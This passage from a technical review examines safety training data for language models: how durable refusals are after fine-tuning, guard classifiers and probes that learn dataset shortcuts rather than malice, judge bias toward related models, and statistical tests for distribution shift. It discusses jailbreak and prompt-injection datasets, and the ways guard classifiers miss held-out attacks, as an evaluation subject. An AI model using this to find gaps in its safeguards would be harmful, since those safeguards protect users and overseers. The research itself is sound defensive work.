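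Adding more safety data sometimes led to more harmful responses. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 0.86% of WildJailbreak's test prompts when safety data made up 10% of the mixture, but to 8.07% when it made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional data brought in noise. Another possibility is that the larger sample contained a smaller share of revised answers. They aimed for equal numbers of revised and unrevised answers, but unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the data, so they may have run short of revised ones.

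### Similarity to later training data

Later training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether refusals last longer when the safety data is unlike the later data.

They began with 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat. To compare texts, they ran each prompt and response through a model without safety training and took its internal activations at the last token of the response. This gives a list of numbers f(z) for each example z. The similarity of a safety example s to a later dataset of N examples is the average cosine similarity

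sim(s) = (1/N) Σ cos(f(s), f(z))

where the sum runs over the later examples, and cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because f(z) depends on the whole text, the measure combines prompt shift and response shift.

Hsiung and colleagues then trained two sizes each of the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 base models on general conversations and on the most similar, least similar or randomly chosen safety examples. The later training data was either harmless, such as Alpaca and SAMSum's chat summaries, or chosen to break refusals. The table gives the harmful-response rates of Llama-2-7B.

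| Safety data | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33% | 55.33% | 55.67% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.00% | 44.67% | 39.00% |
| 5,000 random | 6.67% | 41.33% | 36.67% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.67% | 39.67% | 35.67% |
| All 7,774 | 3.33% | 32.33% | 29.67% |

The least similar examples led to the most durable refusals, but the amount of data mattered more, since training on all 7,774 examples worked better than training on the best subset of 5,000. The most and least similar subsets also overlap heavily, because any two subsets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226.

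Across the four models, the least similar data usually led to a lower harmful-response rate than the most similar data. The difference reached 20 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B trained on 1,000 safety examples and then on SAMSum. The order reversed for Llama-2-7B trained on 5,000 safety examples and then on 100 harmful ones, where the rate was 67.00% with the most similar data and 69.67% with the least similar.

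Some of these differences existed before the later training. Llama-2-13B had an average harmful-response rate of 16.67% after safety training on the 5,000 most similar examples and 10.33% after training on the least similar. Later training on SAMSum raised the rates to 80.33% and 70.00%, so around six points of the final ten-point gap may not be due to durability. Llama-2-7B gives a cleaner comparison because its starting rates were nearly equal, but its gaps after harmless training were only three to seven points.

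Chance could account for gaps of that size. With 1,000 safety examples and later training on Alpaca, the randomly chosen data gave a rate of 56.33%, worse than both the most similar data (48.33%) and the least similar (45.33%). If similarity were the main influence, the random subset should fall between the other two. The differences run in the same direction across models, which makes a real effect plausible, but its size is uncertain.

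### Two different distances

Lee and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both recommend safety data close to the target model's own text, while Hsiung and colleagues recommend safety data that differs from the later training data. These recommendations can both be right because they concern different effects. The safety data's distance from the model's own text affects how much reasoning ability the model loses while it learns to refuse, and its distance from the later training data may affect how well those refusals last. Training could follow both recommendations if, for example, a model learned from refusals in its own words and then trained on terse hospital billing records, which resemble neither its usual answers nor its refusals.

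The two aims can conflict when the later data resembles the model's own text, because safety data that resembles the model's text may then resemble the later data too. This conflict may matter less in practice, since Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers to ordinary questions did little damage to its refusals of direct requests.

An experiment could vary both distances by starting with one set of harmful prompts and two sets of refusals. The target model writes set A, and a model from another family writes set B, with the same instructions, filter and number of examples. The researchers select two later training sets from a large pool of ordinary data. L_A is close to A but far from B, and L_B is close to B but far from A. They train one copy of the target model on A and another on B. Comparing the two copies before the later training shows how distance from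 the model's own text relates to reasoning, over-refusal and harmful responses.

The researchers then train each copy further on L_A and, separately, on L_B. Let h(A, L_B) be the final harmful-response rate after safety training on A and later training on L_B. The effect of similarity to the later data is

½[h(A, L_A) + h(B, L_B)] − ½[h(A, L_B) + h(B, L_A)]

If the harmful-response rates were 30% and 26% for the two similar pairs, and 24% and 20% for the two dissimilar pairs, the averages would be 28% and 22%, and the effect would be 6 percentage points. Both safety sets and both later sets contribute equally to each half of the formula, so if L_A raises the rate by the same number of points after either kind of safety training, perhaps because it contains many lists, that increase cancels out. A constant difference between the copies trained on A and B also cancels out, which addresses the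 unequal starting points in the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues.

Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, since Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point range from the seed alone. Refusals also tend to be similar whoever writes them, so A and B might be too alike for any ordinary data to be close to one and far from the other. The researchers would have to check this before training. If the sets were too similar, they could use source models with very different refusal styles, such as one that refuses in a sentence and another that explains its reasons at length.

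## What happens when training and test data share a source?

A test set can resemble the training data even if no example appears in both, because one pipeline or one model may have produced part of each. This resemblance can inflate the scores of guard classifiers, which developers often train on several merged datasets. Many of these datasets contain only one kind of prompt, such as HarmBench's harmful requests or Dolly's ordinary questions. A classifier trained on both kinds can score well on test data from the same datasets by recognizing each dataset's format, even if it learns nothing about harm.

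Let d stand for the dataset that a prompt x came from. The probability that the prompt is malicious is

P(malicious | x) = Σ P(d | x) P(malicious | x, d)

where the sum runs over all datasets. If each dataset is either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, the second factor is always 1 or 0, and what remains is the probability that x came from one of the malicious datasets. On such data, detecting malice and detecting the malicious datasets are the same task.

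A random split can't reveal the problem because it puts examples from every dataset into both the training and the test data. Suppose a bank trains a classifier on 5,000 attacks from one pipeline, most of which begin with "Imagine you are", and 5,000 customer emails, most of which begin with a greeting. The classifier may be right 99% of the time on a random tenth of this data held back for testing. Once deployed, it may still let through an attack that begins "Dear Sir or Madam" and block a customer who writes "Imagine you are in my position".

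Synthetic data can make the link between origin and label even tighter. *Fence* (2026) describes a pipeline for training small guard classifiers. One of its prompts tells a model that one of two samples is real and safe and the other is synthetic and harmful, and instructs it to decide which is which. If the finished training data followed this rule, any trace of machine writing would predict the harmful label. Classifiers detect such traces easily, as the experiments on source-model fingerprints showed.

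### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied it to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Fomin merged two password datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both.

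The classifiers were linear probes, which use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin took the 4,096 activations h from the last layer at the end of the user's message. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself does not change.

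Fomin compared leave-one-dataset-out evaluation with five-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The table gives the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

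| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked 0.4% of malicious-harmless pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% on datasets left out of training, about 22 times as many. A larger model did not help, since a partial run with Llama-3.3-70B gave a leave-one-dataset-out AUC of 0.910. The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of that model's figures must be slightly off.

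A pooled AUC is hard to interpret here because the scores come from 17 separately trained probes. One probe may give higher scores than another, which lowers the pooled AUC even if each ranks the prompts within its own test dataset well. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so differences in scale may explain part of the gap. These differences would still cause errors in practice, because a company has to choose a threshold before it knows what new prompts will look like.

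Accuracy on individual datasets varied far more than the pooled figures suggest. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | ordinary questions | 0% | 99.6% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| Enron | business emails | 0% | 82.6% |
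| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |

The kind of attack does not predict these results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, yet the probe caught more than twice as large a share of AdvBench. Results also vary with the language model, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The token at which Fomin read the activations matters too. Moving from the end of the user's message to the end of the full prompt raised accuracy on HarmBench to 65.0% but cut it from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails.

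Datasets with a single label do not account for the whole gap. Half the prompts in the dataset jayavibhav are malicious, so its format alone can't reveal the label. The probe still scored 94.5% on the dataset's official test split after training on its other examples, but 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. The builders of a mixed dataset may have obtained its malicious and harmless prompts in different ways, which would give a classifier cues that work only within that dataset. The score fell much less for another mixed dataset, safeguard, from 97.9% to 96.7%.

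### Attempts to remove the shortcut

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations, compared with 5.6% by chance. It reached 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, which makes it easier to inspect than a single activation.

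These features allowed Fomin to look for specific shortcuts. If a feature indicates malice in general, its weight in the classifier should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. Fomin therefore calculated each feature's retention,

r = minimum over datasets of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

and labeled a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts. The count depends strongly on the cutoff, ranging from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

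Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The dataset classifier's high accuracy doesn't prove that they do either, since it shows only that the information is available to a probe.

Seven standard corrections also failed, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing malicious and harmless examples, and training the classifier to ignore information that identifies a dataset. The overall changes in leave-one-dataset-out performance ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points.

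Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets caused the largest loss. It lowered accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points but raised it on LLMail by 21.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets seem to also carry some information about malice. For instance, an email format identifies a few of the datasets, but it may also be a warning sign because attackers hide instructions in emails.

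Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can overestimate generalization if a dataset closely related to the held-out one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A provenance record would help evaluators identify datasets that share a pipeline, source model or parent dataset and leave them out together.

The size of Fomin's gap can't be applied directly to synthetic data, because the collection mixes text by people, such as Enron's emails, with machine-written prompts, such as WildJailbreak's, and Fomin does not report separate gaps for the two kinds. Two synthetic datasets from one source model might be more alike than these datasets are, while a synthetic dataset and real traffic might be less alike. Fomin also works for Zenity, a security vendor, and the paper compares the probes with rival guard classifiers.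 The probes did not always do better in that comparison. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests, while the Llama probe caught 69.7%. The code is public, so others can check the main result.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment, which trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it using one malicious dataset at a time. A probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions reached 98.8% accuracy on held-back examples but only 7.5% on HarmBench and 11.9% on AdvBench. A probe trained with BeaverTails prompts fell from 99.6% to 29.5% on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench. These losses are larger than most of Fomin's, perhaps because a probe trained with a single malicious dataset is less likely to learn anything beyond that dataset's style.

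### From synthetic training data to real conversations

For a guard classifier trained on synthetic data, the most useful test set is a sample of real conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognize when a user's situation is high-stakes, using conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on outside datasets that included human-written text and real dialogues. The researchers' first attempt at generating training data relied too much on specific words to signal high or low stakes. A probe could have learned those words and done well on more data from the same prompt, so they had GPT-4o invent a range of situations first. They also balanced the two labels within the outside datasets, which prevents a probe from scoring well just by recognizing a dataset.

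In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) added synthetic examples to the training data of a small classifier already trained on three datasets, including ToxicChat's real user queries. They fine-tuned a larger model on examples that were difficult for the classifier, used it to generate 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier on those.

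They measured performance in two ways. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It depends on the chosen threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, summarizes performance over all thresholds.

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
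|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On ToxicChat, the classifier became better at ranking prompts by risk but worse at deciding which ones to flag, probably because it was flagging more prompts in general. That causes false alarms on real queries but helps on HarmBench, which has no safe prompts. Precision on HarmBench is therefore always 1, and the F1 scores imply that recall rose from about 72% to 78%. An evaluator who used only HarmBench would have seen the improvement but not the false alarms. If the classifier was flagging more prompts in general, choosing a new threshold on a sample of real conversations could recover much of the loss.

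ToxicChat was part of the classifier's original training data, so this experiment does not show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar source of real conversations. Wrong labels are another problem. In a variant of the method, Ilin and colleagues rewarded the generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. The generator soon began producing safe text when asked for unsafe text, and unsafe text when asked for safe text, so correct classifications were counted as errors. *BARRED* (2026) likewise identifies noisy labels and limited diversity as the main obstacles to training guard classifiers on synthetic data alone.

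### Judges related to the source model

A shared source can also distort a score when a judge model evaluates responses. If GPT-4o writes the training data and judges the responses, it may favor target models that have learned to write like GPT-4o. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two base models on each set of answers. The three source models then judged the trained models against each other on the helpfulness benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

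Suppose that a target model trained on GPT-4o's answers wins a share a of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, and a share b when Gemini is. The relative advantage from the related judge is

(a − b) / (a + b)

The preference leakage score is the average of this and the same quantity for the target model trained on Gemini's answers. If each target model wins 60% of comparisons with its related judge and 40% with the other judge, the score is 20%.

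| Source models and judges | Mistral-7B as target | Qwen-2.5-14B as target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. Since the score measures only how far two judges disagree, a bias in Gemini alone could produce this pattern. A separate test with human labels suggests that other judges can be biased too. In that test, GPT-4 judged pairs of responses in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing that model's response was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other one.

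The effect weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the source model. For Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% when the judge was the source model itself, 8.9% with another model from the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o), and 2.8% with a model from a different series in the same family. The score also rose steadily with the share of training data from the related source model.

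The judges could not reliably recognize responses from their related target models, so asking a judge whether it knows the author would not reveal the bias. A trained classifier could identify which of the three target models wrote a response 82.4% of the time. Style is part of the signal, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to neutralize their style. But paraphrasing did not reduce the bias in the test with human labels, where it rose from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3 points.

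Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored responses from their own model family, and that those responses were also more predictable to them. The average log-probability per token was 0.69 higher for same-family responses, so a typical token was about twice as probable. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The effect was present in every family tested, whereas *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. A judge's family alone is therefore not enough to predict how biased it will be.

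These experiments concern general quality, and the effect on harmful-response rates could be smaller. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A flat refusal to explain how to make a poison is also easy to classify. Vague or partial answers depend more on the judge's preferences, and a judge might be more lenient toward those written in a familiar style.

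### Training a judge on different sources

The data used to train a judge can also change how much it favors text from its own model. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this with the Llama models they had trained on answers to Dolly's questions. The models compared pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, with each pair shown in both orders. The self-preference score is the judge's average preference for summaries by the original Llama model minus its average preference for summaries by other writers, so zero means no preference.

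| Training data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Small source models, single | 0.193 | 0.122 |
| Small source models, multi | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Scores were lower with multi-source data than with single-source data in all four comparisons, including those with medium and large source models. The gaps were small, from 0.007 to 0.053. Part of the overall fall seems to come from fine-tuning itself, because the 8B judge's score dropped from 0.258 to 0.193 even when it was trained on its own answers.

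After training on human data, the 8B judge chose every writer's summaries almost exactly half the time. It no longer preferred any writer's summaries, but it may also have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones, since choosing at random would also produce a self-preference score of zero. A lower score is an improvement only if the judge keeps that ability.

A safer approach is to compare the suspect judge with a control judge from an unrelated family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) sets out such a check for an AI dental coach. The researchers flag a bias only if the suspect judge's preference differs from the control judge's in the expected direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Adding a second judge from the same family is less useful because, according to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced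 Bias* (2026), agreement between related models does not count as independent verification.

### Models tested on benchmarks they helped build

A model might also have an advantage on test tasks it wrote itself, even when no judge scores the answers. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) checked a secure-programming benchmark for this advantage. Their pipeline writes a specification for a web application, tests of whether the application works, and attacks that exploit likely weaknesses. The benchmark runs a model's code and counts it as secure if it passes the tests and resists the attacks. Scoring therefore involves no judge that the code's style could sway.

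GPT-5 directed the construction of 40 tasks, using trial solutions from itself and three other models. Von Arx and colleagues then built 40 alternative tasks with Gemini 3 Pro directing and none of the first group of models involved. They tested both groups of builders and six models that had built neither set. The two sets ranked the models very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure, where 1 means an identical order.

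A lower score on one set of tasks does not by itself indicate bias, because that set may be harder. Von Arx and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the six neutral models' scores on the two sets and checked whether the builders scored higher on their own tasks than the line predicted. They found no systematic advantage.

This is good evidence against a large advantage for individual builders, but it does not rule out a small one. The models range from the weak Qwen2.5-7B to the strong Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a few extra points for the builders would barely change the ranking. Six models is also a small sample for fitting a line. All six are related to the builders, as GPT-4o is to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is to Gemini 3 Pro. If the advantage extended to a whole family, as it does with some judges, the supposedly neutral models would share it and the fitted line would understate it.

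Scores can also change even when rankings stay the same. Von Arx and colleagues used their pipeline to write new tests and attacks for an older benchmark whose tests human experts had written. On the same programming tasks, 70% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's solutions were rated secure with the experts' tests and 54% with the generated ones. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the generated attacks covered more weaknesses and a manual review found only one of 71 unsound.

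## How can one test whether two subsets differ in distribution?

Two samples of text differ even when they come from the same pipeline. A two-sample test measures the difference and estimates how often chance would produce one at least as large if both samples came from the same distribution, which is the null hypothesis. The test rejects this hypothesis if that probability is low, usually below 5%. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 methods for this and related tasks. Two of them suit text well. One trains a classifier to tell the samples apart, and the other compares how similar examples are within and between the samples.

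### The classifier two-sample test

If two sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test based on this fact. It has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from the two sets, and label those from one set 0 and those from the other 1.
2. Shuffle all the examples and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
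3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
4. Calculate its accuracy t on the n held-out examples.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the null hypothesis is true, and reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below the chosen level.

Under the null hypothesis, every held-out prediction is a coin toss, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with n trials and a probability of 1/2. For large n, the accuracy t is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Dividing its distance from 1/2 by the standard deviation gives

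z = (t − 1/2) / √(1/(4n)) = 2√n (t − 1/2)

Suppose a classifier labels 560 of 1,000 held-out prompts correctly. Then z = 2 × 31.6 × 0.06, or about 3.8. Guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the two sets of prompts almost certainly differ in distribution.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects one. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

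power = Φ((ε√n − c/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and c is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With a true accuracy of 56%, the power is about 98% for 1,000 held-out examples but only 33% for 100. However, holding out more examples leaves fewer for training. Flexible classifiers can find more complicated differences, but they need more training examples.

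### Total variation distance

A p-value does not measure how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance does. For two distributions of prompts, p and q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when no prompt can occur in both. Suppose only three prompts exist, and they make up 50%, 30% and 20% of one subset and 40%, 30% and 30% of the other. The distance is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, which is also the share of prompts in one subset that someone would have to replace to match the proportions in the other.

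Real prompts are too varied for anyone to list their probabilities, but a classifier provides indirect evidence. The best possible strategy is to assign each example to the set in which it is more probable. For balanced classes, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that this strategy has an error rate of 1/2 − TV/2. No real classifier can do better, so a true accuracy of a implies that

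TV(p, q) ≥ 2a − 1

A true accuracy of 56% would therefore imply a distance of at least 0.12. But the 56% here is an estimate from 1,000 examples. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at least about 53.4%, which lowers the bound on the distance to about 0.07. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops such bounds for any score a classifier assigns to the examples and any cutoff on that score.

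### The limit on a score gap

Total variation distance limits how much a change of test prompts can move a safety score. Take a fixed model and a fixed judge, and let h(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful response to prompt x, as labelled by the judge. The harmful-response rate on a subset is the average of h(x) over its prompts. The gap between two subsets is

|Σ p(x) h(x) − Σ q(x) h(x)| ≤ TV(p, q)

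The inequality holds because h(x) is always between 0 and 1. The prompts that are more common in the first subset have a combined share there that is TV higher than in the second, and the remaining prompts have a combined share that is lower by the same amount. The harmful-response rates therefore differ most when the model always responds harmfully to the prompts that are more common in the first subset and never to the rest. In the example with three prompts, the rates cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points.

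The gap is at most the distance, but this limit is less useful in practice because a classifier gives only a minimum for the distance. If the classifier is 56% accurate, the distance is at least 0.12 but could still be 0.9, so the result doesn't show that the gap is small.

A weak classifier can miss a difference that matters. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, cannot detect differences beyond word frequency. The paper instead uses a small language model, which can also learn from grammar, content and style. Suppose one subset puts a harmful request before a long story and another puts the same request after the same story. The word counts are identical, so a bag-of-words classifier cannot distinguish the subsets, yet a model might refuse nearly all of the first and comply with much of the second.

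Safety scores can show that a classifier is weak. Suppose a model's harmful-response rate is 40% on one subset and 10% on another. Someone could guess which subset a prompt came from by running the model on it and choosing the first subset if the response is harmful and the second otherwise. These guesses would be right for 40% of prompts from the first subset and 90% from the second, an average of 65%. The distance between the subsets must therefore be at least 0.3. A classifier with 56% accuracy detects a distance of only 0.12, less than half of that.

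A strong classifier doesn't show that the gap is large either, because it may rely on features that have nothing to do with safety, such as source-model fingerprints. An accuracy of 99% implies a distance of at least 0.98, which is compatible with almost any gap, including zero. For example, Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that their tests distinguished real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. When they instead described each image with features from a network trained on natural photographs, they could rank the generators by quality. A similar approach for prompts would be to train the classifier on features such as topic, kind of harm and sentence form.

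The limit also applies only to test prompts. When two training datasets differ, the model itself changes, so a tiny distance can have a large effect. For example, the command-only and mixed-form training data of Klerings and colleagues differed in only 1% of examples, which put them at most 0.01 apart. Models trained on them had average attack success rates of 41% and 12%.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

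Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, requires no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two examples are. In the form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take from work by Gretton and colleagues, it is

MMD(P, Q) = E k(z, z′) [both from P] + E k(z, z′) [both from Q] − 2 E k(z, z′) [one from each]

where E stands for an average over random pairs. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within the first set, 0.36 within the second and 0.30 between them. The MMD is then 0.40 + 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.16.

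A permutation test can show whether an MMD of 0.16 is larger than chance would produce. The researcher pools the examples, randomly reassigns them to two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD. Repeating this 999 times gives the values to expect if both subsets come from the same distribution. If four of them are at least 0.16, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, where the added ones count the original split. The same procedure works for almost any measure of difference, including a classifier's accuracy if the researcher retrains the classifier after each shuffle.

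The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two sets' average features. With some kernels, called universal, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, but the test may need very large samples to detect a difference. One such kernel counts only exact matches, and a small sample of long responses may contain none. By contrast, if the only feature is the judge's label (1 for harmful, 0 for safe), the MMD is the squared difference in harmful-response rates, and no other difference between the texts affects it.

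### An application to model outputs

Gao and colleagues used the MMD to check whether companies that sell access to a language model serve the version its developer published. A company may, for example, store the weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues compared responses with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The kernel is zero for responses to different prompts, so the test measures only response shift.

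They first tested the method on changes they had made themselves, using 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The changes included lower precision and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of only ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level. It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

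They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The responses from 11 of them differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases. These services have probably changed since then, but the result suggests that provenance records for data generated through a commercial service should include the provider and the date as well as the model.

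Gao and colleagues also found that the MMD was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on the programming test HumanEval (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models had very different outputs but similar scores, often because both failed nearly every task in different ways. Safety tests could produce the same pattern, since two models may refuse the same requests in very different words.

The MMD needs the similarity of every pair of examples, so doubling the sample quadruples the work. Nearest-neighbour tests are an alternative for large datasets. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, represent each example as a list of numbers and count how many of the n₁ examples in a reference set have another reference example as their nearest neighbour. With n examples in total, the expected count under the null hypothesis is

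n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1)

With 1,000 examples in each set, that is about 500, and a much higher count suggests the sets differ. In speed trials, this test worked at sample sizes where the MMD ran out of memory.

### Different tests on the same texts

Tests can give different results because they detect different kinds of differences. In *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, Park, Choi and Jeon (2025) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase hotel reviews, Quora questions, questions from the SQuAD2 dataset and sentences from CNN articles. They did this twice with the same settings, so the two sets of paraphrases should have the same distribution. They then converted the texts into vectors and compared the sets with four standard tests.

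For the Quora questions at a temperature of 0.1, two of the tests found a highly significant difference and two found none.

| Test | What it compares | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling's T² | average difference between paired texts | below 0.001 |
| Nploc | average difference between paired texts | below 0.001 |
| Energy test | whole distributions, ignoring the pairs | 0.109 |
| Ball test | whole distributions, ignoring the pairs | 0.359 |

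Hotelling's T² and Nploc compare the two paraphrases of each question. This removes the large differences between questions, so even a tiny shift can be significant if it occurs consistently across 24,714 pairs. The energy and ball tests pool all the questions, so variation in topic can hide such a shift. But Hotelling's T² and Nploc test only the average, so they would miss a change in the variety of the responses that left the average unchanged.

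Five temperatures and four text collections gave 20 such comparisons. All four tests rejected the null hypothesis in 14 of them, and no test rejected it in four. If the null hypothesis were true, each test should have rejected it in about one comparison at the 5% level. Park and colleagues conclude that the standard tests reject too easily. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the tests were right and something changed between the two runs, such as the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI was serving.

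Park and colleagues also proposed a test that compares how the texts group into clusters. They ran it with two to five clusters in each comparison, and it rejected the null hypothesis in 24 of 80 runs. The number of clusters often changed the conclusion. Researchers should choose the test and its settings before they look at the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever p-value supports the conclusion they prefer.

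### Four common traps

Length alone can separate two sets, such as people's short answers to Dolly's questions and models' much longer ones. Length also affects the MMD in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because they padded short responses with a special token, and two short responses match wherever both have padding. A simple check is to train a second classifier on length alone. If it does nearly as well as the full classifier, the test has shown little beyond a difference in length.

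Near-duplicates can make two sets look different when both come from the same distribution. Suppose a team runs one pipeline twice with different random samples of seeds, and each run writes ten near-copies of a prompt per seed. A random split puts copies of almost every prompt in both the training and held-out parts. A classifier trained to tell the runs apart can then memorize which run each prompt came from and score close to 100%. Keeping each seed's examples on the same side of the split prevents this.

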